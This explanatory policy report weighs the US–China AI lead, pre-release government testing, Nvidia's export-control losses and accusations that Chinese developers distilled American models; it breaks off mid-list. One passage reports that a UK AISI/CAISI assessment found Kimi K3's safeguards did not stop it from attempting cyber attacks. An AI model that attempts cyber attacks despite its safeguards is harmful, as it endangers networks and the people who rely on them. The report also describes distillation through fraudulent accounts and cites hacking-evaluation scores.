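| Stanford's 2026 AI Index | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Its model V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | The same DeepSeek model and American models | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top American and Chinese models | About 3% |
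| UK AISI, before August 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch | Open-weight models and the frontier | About 4 months |
| Epoch, autumn 2026 | The Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a broad index | 65 points to 47 |

#### Why the measures differ

A small percentage gap can hide a long lag if the test is too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on hacking challenges DeepSeek's model scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Abiri uses older figures from Stanford to show how quickly the gap closed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But once the leading models get nearly every answer right, the gap on such a test has to be small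 whichever country is ahead.

Ratings by users have a similar weakness. Stanford has used ratings from the website Arena, where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The gap in these ratings fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If two models have ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, a gap of about 2.7%, the usual rating formula implies that voters choose the higher-rated model only 56% of the time. Many voters ask questions that either model can answer well.

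DeepSeek and CAISI reported different results because they used different tests. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the scores and included some that were not public, so developers had less opportunity to prepare for them. It concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls, which is a reason to check its work. But it published its method, and it reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

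CAISI combines the tests by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, both on the same scale:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))**

DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI converts the lag to months by using the trend for the best American models to find when they reached DeepSeek's score.

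Kimi K3 looked weakest at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi in none. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary.

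The gap also depends on when it is measured, since it looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. In the spring, The Decoder based the headline of *China is falling behind in the AI race* on CAISI's report on DeepSeek. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By November, new American models had pulled ahead again.

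Most of these estimates measure the lag from the day a model is released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It cites Epoch's average lag of seven months for Chinese models. Six to eight months therefore seems the most reasonable estimate for general ability. The relevant lag is probably longer for an official worried about cyber attacks and shorter for a company worried about losing customers.

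### A 30-day test and an eight-month lead

Suppose an American developer is ready to release a model on 1 January and a Chinese developer will release an equally good one on 1 September, 243 days later. A new law requires the American developer to let the government test the model for 30 days before release. The effect on the lead is:

**New lead = old lead − delay to the American model + delay to the Chinese model**

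If the Chinese developer is unaffected, the lead falls to 213 days, a loss of about 12%. But the American developer can do some of its other pre-release work during the test. If 20 days of that work overlap with the test, the law delays the release by ten days. If 30 days overlap, there is no delay.

The Chinese developer may also need the American model to finish its own. It can train on the model's answers, imitate features that have proved popular, or buy training material that has become cheaper. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. If the Chinese developer cannot start learning from the American model until its release, delaying that release also delays the Chinese model, though by less.

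| Case | Delay to the American model | Delay to the Chinese model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 days | 0 days | 243 days |
| Chinese developer unaffected | 30 days | 0 days | 213 days |
| Test overlaps with 20 days of other work | 10 days | 0 days | 233 days |
| Half the delay passes on to China | 30 days | 15 days | 228 days |
| All of the delay passes on to China | 30 days | 30 days | 243 days |

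It is uncertain how much an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation shortens their lag by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk thinks that without any help from American progress they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also separate what China can do with its own talent, data and chips from what it gets from the United States. They argue that officials should ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down, which today's lag does not show. A long test could also give spies more time to steal a model's parameters, because they do not have to wait for its release.

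#### Why the delay does not accumulate

A 30-day government test would make the country lose another 30 days with every new model only if it also slowed research. Opponents of a testing law sometimes talk as if this would happen in any case. Suppose the American developer finishes a model every 120 days and the Chinese developer always matches it 243 days later. If researchers start on the next model while the government tests the last one, each release comes 30 days late, but releases are still 120 days apart. If they have to wait until the test is over, releases are 150 days apart. The table counts from the day the American developer finishes its first model.

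| Model | Chinese release | American release if research continues | Lead | American release if research waits | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 243 | Day 30 | 213 days | Day 30 | 213 days |
| Second | Day 363 | Day 150 | 213 days | Day 180 | 183 days |
| Third | Day 483 | Day 270 | 213 days | Day 330 | 153 days |
| Fourth | Day 603 | Day 390 | 213 days | Day 480 | 123 days |
| Ninth | Day 1,203 | Day 990 | 213 days | Day 1,230 | −27 days |

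The United States loses 30 days only once if research continues during each delay, but if research waits, the delays add up and the Chinese developer is ahead by the ninth model, after a little over three years. The second calculation assumes that Chinese developers stay on schedule even as American releases become less frequent, which is unlikely if Chinese developers learn from those releases.

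A test could slow research by occupying the engineers or computers needed for the next model, or by postponing revenue that would have paid for it. A rule could also stop a developer from using a new model in its own research, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does. An official should therefore ask a company whether its researchers would have to stop during a test and, if so, why.

Limits on compute would shorten the American lead more. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so by that estimate a rule that halved American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could regulate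 without an agreement with China.

### Whether a short lead is worth keeping

Abiri rejects the idea of a durable lead because American advantages have not lasted. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, and the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure, but Chinese developers still narrowed the gap. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Abiri concludes that a country that abandons safety rules accepts permanent risks for an advantage that lasts months.

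He is right that no single model gives a lasting advantage, but a country can stay ahead by releasing new ones. If Chinese developers match every American model after seven months, the United States is always seven months ahead. His figures for the narrowing gap also end in February 2025, and some later measures show it widening again.

The best argument that a short lead matters is that it might grow by itself. Suppose a developer's AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research, and a rival reaches the same point six months later. In those six months, the leader does research that would previously have taken a year. If its newer models then speed up research even more, the rival falls further behind. Losing a month just before research first speeds up could matter much more than losing a month today. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development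 makes this more plausible, but it does not show that the research has become faster by any particular amount.

The argument assumes that the United States has a lead worth protecting and that regulation could lose it, and it is hard for both to be true. If Chinese developers can catch up with anything within months, the United States has little lead to protect. It will not lose its lead because of a 30-day test if chips and money will keep it ahead for years. The argument is strongest when the lead is only a few months but is about to grow quickly, and an official who relies on it should explain why that is the case now.

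### Comparing the two dangers

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries who did not share American values. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the fear that an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful technology in history. UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 gives this fear some support. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. Moonshot has also published the model's parameters. If Chinese developers led the field and released models with similar safeguards in the same way, anyone could download the most dangerous hacking model in the world.

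Abiri thinks racing makes countries less safe by bringing forward cyber attacks and misinformation first, then biological weapons, and eventually systems nobody can control. Because rivals can match new abilities within months, a country that hurries to build a dangerous model soon faces the same danger from abroad. One objection is that an American rule would not stop a Chinese developer from building such a model. The objection is weaker if Chinese developers depend on American releases, because holding back a dangerous American model would then also delay the Chinese one.

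A legislator can compare the dangers even without precise figures. Suppose losing the lead would be five times as bad as a major accident, and a rule would reduce the chance of that accident from 3% to 1%. The rule is worth having unless it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than 0.4 percentage points. A long halt to American research might well do that, but a 30-day test that overlaps with other work probably would not. Someone who thinks losing the lead would be a hundred times as bad as the accident could reasonably reject the test if it raised that chance by more than 0.02 points.

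"Losing" also needs a definition. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the two countries have different aims. American companies lead in large models and the software built on them, while China leads in AI for machines such as robots and wants its own supply of chips. China could overtake the United States in one of these fields without gaining a military advantage.

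### How large a lead would be enough

*La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article published in Spanish by El Financiero, reports that leading American developers had backed some form of slowdown by autumn 2026, but that neither the Trump administration nor the Chinese government seemed willing to slow down. The article adds that it is unclear how a slowdown would change the competition. Sacks, who no longer works for the White House, put the American position most directly when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

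The administration has not always acted on that view. In June it approved the 30-day testing order and restricted two of Anthropic's models. Officials evidently accept some delay when they consider a danger serious enough.

No official seems to have said how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Amodei wrote in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that they should make the lead as large as possible, but he did not say how large would be enough.

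Qian thinks the reluctance comes less from test results than from a belief that China has other advantages that will soon bring it ahead, and disputes several of them:

- **Talent:** Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.
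- **Data:** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same material.

These points weaken the idea that China has a hidden advantage, but they don't show how much delay would be safe. An official who says the United States can't risk a slowdown could make the claim testable by stating how large a lead would be enough and which tests would measure it. The lead may soon grow. In November 2026, people familiar with two Chinese developers said that new American chip restrictions and defences against distillation threatened to delay their next models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that the lead could reach nine months. If it does, and officials still say that every month counts, the size of the lead was probably not their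 main reason for opposing the rules.

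## Export controls and the losses of chip makers

The chip restrictions that threaten to delay Chinese models also cost American chip makers sales. Nvidia's losses are the best documented, because a company with listed shares has to tell investors how much revenue a rule has cost it. Nvidia makes three separate claims about export controls:

- They stop sales that it would otherwise have made within months.
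- They shut it out of a Chinese market worth about $50 billion a year.
- In the long run, they help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei replace American chips as the technical standard.

Nvidia's figures support the first claim for 2025, but its statements to investors contradict that claim for late 2026. The other two claims also depend on what the Chinese government would have done without the controls.

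### The H20 rule of April 2025

China provided $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted in Today Headline's *Nvidia stock dives as chipmaker sees $5.5 billion hit*. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell Chinese customers the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for them.

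NVIDIA (2025) reported that in the quarter that ended on 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the rule, which then kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It also recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the next quarter.

An official shouldn't add the charge to the lost sales, because one is a cost and the other is revenue. When Nvidia loses a sale before making the chip, it avoids the production cost. Without the charge, the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would have been 71.3%. If the H20 earned the same margin, $8 billion in lost sales would have cost Nvidia about $5.7 billion in gross profit. The charge reduced profit by its full amount, equal to the gross profit on about $6.3 billion of ordinary sales, because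 Nvidia had already spent or promised the money.

These claims have held up fairly well. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but reduced this because it could reuse some of the materials. According to Asianet Newsable, it later sold $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. The Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis had predicted $10 billion in lost sales, and Nvidia's figures for the two quarters add up to $10.5 billion. Chinese companies had been buying the chip until the rule was imposed, so the losses have no other obvious cause. Some of these companies may have been stockpiling in fear of a ban, in which case their later orders would have fallen somewhat anyway.

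Nvidia also had room to make more of these chips. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2025 that "if we have more orders, we can build more" (Axios, *Nvidia revenue soars, but China chip sales screech to a halt*, 2025). In September the company publicly denied that making the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips. Nvidia therefore can't have replaced most of the lost H20 sales by making something else.

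Nvidia reported that its revenue grew 65% to $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. If Chinese customers had kept buying $8 billion of H20 chips a quarter, Nvidia would have sold about $26.5 billion more, and its revenue would have grown 86%. This is a high estimate because it assumes that Beijing would have let its companies keep buying.

The rule also required AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, to get a licence for the chip it had designed for China, and AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million. Any competitive harm to Nvidia was therefore relative to Chinese suppliers, not to AMD.

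### When a lost customer costs nothing

By late 2026, customers wanted more of Nvidia's newest chips than it could make. A company in that position can lose a customer and still sell the same chips to someone else.

Suppose a chip maker can produce 100 chips a quarter, and Chinese customers want 20 of them. An export control then has this effect:

**Lost sales = the smaller of capacity and total demand − the smaller of capacity and demand outside China**

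| Demand outside China | Sales without the control | Sales with the control | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 chips | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 chips | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 chips | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 70 chips | 90 | 70 | 20 |

The control costs the company nothing if customers outside China want at least 100 chips. If they want 90, the company loses ten sales. If they want 80 or fewer, it loses all 20 sales to China.

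The reasoning fails for stock that can be sold in only one market. Suppose a chip designed for China costs $5,000 to make and sells for $12,000. If the government bans the sale before production begins, the company can use the factory's time for another chip and may lose nothing. If the ban comes after the chip is finished and nobody else will buy it, the company loses the $5,000 it spent as well as the $7,000 profit. Most of the H20 charge was a loss of this kind. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recorded another charge of $0.4 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments for the H200, a more powerful chip that it could sell to China under licence. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) takes that figure from Nvidia's quarterly filing.

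An export control can also reduce a company's revenue by lowering prices, even when the company sells everything it makes. If Chinese buyers could compete for the same 100 chips, the company might be able to charge more for each one.

The limit on supply may also end. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $390 billion at the end of October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). With two years' notice, a chip maker that expected Chinese orders might have arranged to produce 120 chips instead of 100. If a control led it to produce only 100, it would lose sales even though it sold every chip it made. It would lose more if demand elsewhere fell after it had committed to buy the parts.

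Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on 1 December that she saw no data showing that spending on AI equipment would peak in 2027 or 2028. She also said that some smaller cloud companies were recalculating how much they could afford to build because borrowing had become more expensive. Taiwan's UDN reported both remarks in *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡*. Nvidia benefits when investors expect the boom to last, so an official should check her forecast against cloud companies' own spending plans.

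### Suppliers without a queue of buyers

Most American companies that sell technology to China do not have customers waiting for everything they make. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva studied such companies in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. They used supply-chain data to identify American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls, and tracked the suppliers' share prices, accounts and business relationships.

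The suppliers became more likely to stop selling to the targeted customers and to Chinese customers the controls did not cover. Crosignani and his co-authors found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements explained, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profits, bank loans and employment also fell.

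This is good evidence that export controls can harm American companies. The share prices alone would be weaker evidence, since many of the suppliers belong to the same industry, but the fall in profits and employment suggests that investors were right to expect a loss. The study also shows that companies can lose more than the forbidden sales, because some suppliers gave up lawful business too. The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects expected profits over many years, so an official cannot compare it directly with one year's lost sales.

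Nvidia in 2026 could sell to other customers the chips that its Chinese customers would have bought. A company that makes specialised components for one Chinese manufacturer usually can't do this. An official who hears a complaint about an export control should therefore ask how long other customers are waiting for the same product.

### The $50 billion market

In May 2025 Kress told investors that the Chinese market for AI chips would grow to nearly $50 billion and that losing it would have "a material adverse impact" on Nvidia and benefit its foreign competitors, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. In August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called China a $50 billion opportunity for the company, one that would grow by 50% a year, as Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports.

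A $50 billion market is plausible. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, a rate of $32 billion a year for a single weakened chip. But a company's loss is smaller than the market it cannot enter. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Half of $50 billion is $25 billion. If Beijing allowed its companies to buy only half of what they wanted, Nvidia would sell $12.5 billion. If it could sell four fifths of those chips to someone else, the American controls would cost it $2.5 billion. The last two shares are invented, since Nvidia's claim includes no figures for either.

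#### Beijing's part in the losses

The US government has twice allowed Nvidia to resume some sales to China, which helps separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese policy. In August 2025 it began to license some H20 sales and expected 15% of the revenue in return. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the next quarter if political tensions eased. But the Chinese government objected to the chip, citing security risks, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it.

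In November 2025 Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). VectorShift, which summarises such calls, puts H20 sales for the quarter at only about $50 million. Nvidia's total sales under these licences were about $60 million.

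In December 2025 the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% tariff. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) describes the first deliveries, which made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

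Sales rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter. But on 17 November Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped these shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Earlier that month Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

| Quarter ending | What Washington allowed | What Beijing did | Sales of these chips to China |
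|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 sales until 9 April | Let companies buy | About $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | No H20 sales without a licence | Had nothing to approve | None |
| October 2025 | Some H20 sales under licence | Objected to the chip | About $50 million |
| April 2026 | H200 sales to selected customers | Had not approved imports | None |
| July 2026 | H200 sales to selected customers | Let in small quantities | Less than $0.9 billion |
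| October 2026 | H200 sales to selected customers | Withheld approval for large-scale imports | $2.4 billion |

Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover when Washington relaxed its export controls, which suggests that the controls were not the only obstacle. In the quarter to October 2025, H20 sales were less than 1% of the $8 billion Nvidia had expected to lose in an earlier quarter. Under the principle of non-attribution, the American rule is clearly to blame for the losses between April and July 2025, but Beijing is responsible for much of what Nvidia failed to sell afterwards.

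Nvidia could reply that the American controls caused Beijing's policy. Chinese companies bought $17 billion of Nvidia's products in fiscal 2025, and Beijing began to object to the H20 only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply at any time. That gave Beijing good reason to prefer domestic suppliers. But China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips for years before the H20 rule, so it might have limited purchases anyway once its own chips improved. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each reason mattered.

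The terms of the licences were a smaller obstacle. In a filing that Fortune (2025) quotes, Nvidia warned that paying the US government a percentage of its revenue could "harm our competitive position" and help competitors that did not have to pay. At 15%, the payment on $60 million of sales would have been $9 million, though it would have mattered much more if the expected billions in orders had arrived.

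### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. *KI-Chips*, a German stock-market report, says the limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

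The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Kress, then interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue, because customers were already waiting for advanced chips such as Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest. The Vanguard USA (2026) takes both statements from TechCrunch. Her words on the 17 November call, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, were slightly more cautious: "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong".

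Kress was more definite two weeks later, telling an investor conference on 1 December that the controls would not affect Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding others, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. UDN reports that Nvidia learned of the rule the evening before it announced its results, took it into account, and still raised the forecast from 70% to 75%.

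That increase alone doesn't show that the rule is harmless, since Nvidia might have raised the forecast further without the rule. Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would bring the next year's revenue to about $741 billion. If the rule cost what Jefferies forecast, Nvidia would have expected $785 billion to $803 billion without it, or growth of 85% to 90%. More important, Kress said that customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply even at 75% growth. If that is correct, Nvidia could not have made the chips for those extra sales, and the rule costs it little or nothing that year.

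Jefferies' range could still be a reasonable estimate of the orders the rule puts at risk. Those orders become a loss to Nvidia only if they disappear and no other customer replaces them. Before quoting $62 billion as the cost of the rule, an official should check whether the figure allows for resale.

Kress's statements also fit Nvidia's recent results. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July and forecast $108 billion for the next, assuming it would sell no computing chips for data centres in China. It then reported $115.8 billion for that next quarter, including $2.4 billion from China. Without the revenue from China, the total would still have been $113.4 billion, more than $5 billion above the forecast. China's direct share of revenue had fallen from 13% in fiscal 2025 to about 2%.

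The new rule could affect more revenue than that 2% suggests, because the figure excludes chips that Nvidia sells to foreign data centres with Chinese tenants. Nvidia reportedly asked its partners to stop delivering AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). One cloud company complained that it had 90 days to apply for a licence and nobody knew how. Kress's assurance is about Nvidia's sales and does not address the losses of a data-centre operator in Malaysia that has bought servers and lost its Chinese tenants.

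Nvidia's share price cannot settle the disagreement. The shares fell 4.1% on the day of the announcement, less than the 5.3% fall in an index of chip makers, but the rule may have depressed the other companies' shares too. Nvidia was also in the middle of a scandal, and Huang had just lost his job because of it, though the board reinstated him on 23 November. *US-Chip-Exportregel* (2026) reports that the shares fell by up to 13% during trading on 20 November, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting.

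### Whether the controls strengthen Huawei

Nvidia's long-run argument, which doesn't depend on this year's sales, is that Chinese developers who can't buy its chips will buy Huawei's instead. Huang said in May 2025 that export controls should strengthen American platforms, "not drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals", according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. Huawei can spend the revenue from those sales on better chips, while developers rewrite their software to run on them. If Chinese open-weight models then run best on Huawei's chips, companies in other countries have a reason to buy those chips too.

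The cost of rewriting software can make a chip maker's losses outlast an export control. Suppose a Chinese developer has moved to Huawei's chips during a ban and would save $10 million a year by returning to Nvidia's. If rewriting its software again costs $30 million, it needs three years to recover the expense, and it may not return if it expects another ban before then. In that case, Nvidia would keep losing this customer's orders even after Washington lifted the control.

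#### Output and quality

Huawei has made progress, but it cannot yet meet China's demand. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum, and he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Even if Huawei met its plan, it would make only as many 910Cs in 2026 as there were H200 chips stuck in Hong Kong.

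When the US government restricted the H20, Rasgon wrote that the chip was well below "already-available Chinese alternatives" and that the ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. But Chinese companies had been ordering billions of dollars of H20s each quarter, which they would hardly have done if they could get enough better chips at home. Huawei's chips have also been harder to use for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on them and gone back to Nvidia's, though it still used Huawei's to run the model.

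The gap in quality may be growing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be about 17 times as powerful by late 2027. His estimate relies on the companies' published plans, which either company could miss or exceed. But Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* reports that Huawei and a Chinese mobile operator tested Ascend hardware on a live network in June 2026. The test shows the chips can run a model for customers, which is easier than training one.

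The supply limit also weakens Nvidia's claim that controls enrich Huawei. If Chinese companies already buy every chip Huawei can make, a ban on Nvidia's chips does not increase Huawei's sales volume. The ban may let Huawei charge higher prices, and it gives developers a stronger reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. But to sell many more chips, Huawei would have to make more, and the United States restricts the equipment and memory it would need.

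#### Chinese complaints about scarce chips

Chinese developers themselves describe the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to computing power could make a future model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Moonshot may need 12 months or more between major models instead of six, so its next one, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

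These statements deserve some weight because listed companies usually play down such harm, but these companies could also be blaming the shortage for delays that have other causes.

The shortage shows that Chinese suppliers haven't yet replaced Nvidia, but it doesn't refute the long-run claim, because scarcity gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in domestic chips. The Straits Times reports that these companies now treat home-grown chips as a priority instead of a back-up plan. If the controls work as intended, they could cause both a shortage now and stronger Chinese suppliers in ten years.

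#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have worked hard to get American chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 24% of China's AI computing power comes from rented access abroad and 22% from smuggling. An analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30%. These figures are all estimates because smugglers and their customers do not publish data.

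Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, look for signs of smuggling in trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records the country where goods were made and Taiwan records the country it first ships them to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China.

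The prices of servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia are more suspicious. Their average value was $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers but typical of those with advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, but part of their evidence is private. Customs data also cannot show which chips are inside a server or whether each shipment was illegal.

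This trade supports part of Nvidia's argument, because it shows that Chinese developers still prefer American chips. They would not pay smugglers or rent chips abroad if Huawei's were a good substitute. But the first buyer of a smuggled chip has already paid Nvidia for it, so an estimate of Nvidia's lost Chinese sales that ignores smuggling and rental will be too high. Stricter enforcement would end some of those sales, though Nvidia could replace them as long as other customers are waiting.

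#### The American standard

The last part of the claim, that the world will adopt Chinese technology as its standard, has the least support so far. Huawei can export few chips while its Chinese customers are short of them. In its results for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia also reported new software that makes the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 run better on its hardware. More than a year after the H20 rule, people outside China could still run leading Chinese models on American chips.

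Beijing's conduct makes it harder to blame the controls for what happens next. It held back hundreds of thousands of H200 chips while its own developers were short of computing power. If it did so to protect Huawei, allowing more sales of American chips to China would not have stopped Huawei's rise, because Beijing would have limited the sales itself. If it did so mainly because Washington might cut off the supply again, Nvidia's argument is stronger. A long period in which the United States allowed sales without interruption would show which explanation is right, but neither government seems likely to permit one.

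## Complaints about Chinese developers: copied models and low prices

American developers say that Chinese companies make up for scarce chips partly by training their models on answers from American ones, and then charge less for the result. This complaint combines three claims: that a Chinese company copied an American model, that copying made its own model much more capable, and that the American developer lost sales as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can collect millions of answers without improving its model much, and even a much-improved model may sell only to customers who would never have paid American prices.

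### The accusations

In distillation, a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, have the stronger model remove errors from the training data, or have it grade the weaker model's work. The technique is common and usually legitimate. Google, for example, uses it to make its faster and cheaper Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). American developers object when competitors distill their models, because their terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to build rival models.

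OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such copying in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillation. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible. Both reports appear in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on national security.

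The most detailed accusation was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity up to August. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it accuses at least seven Chinese developers and attributes these exchanges to four of them:

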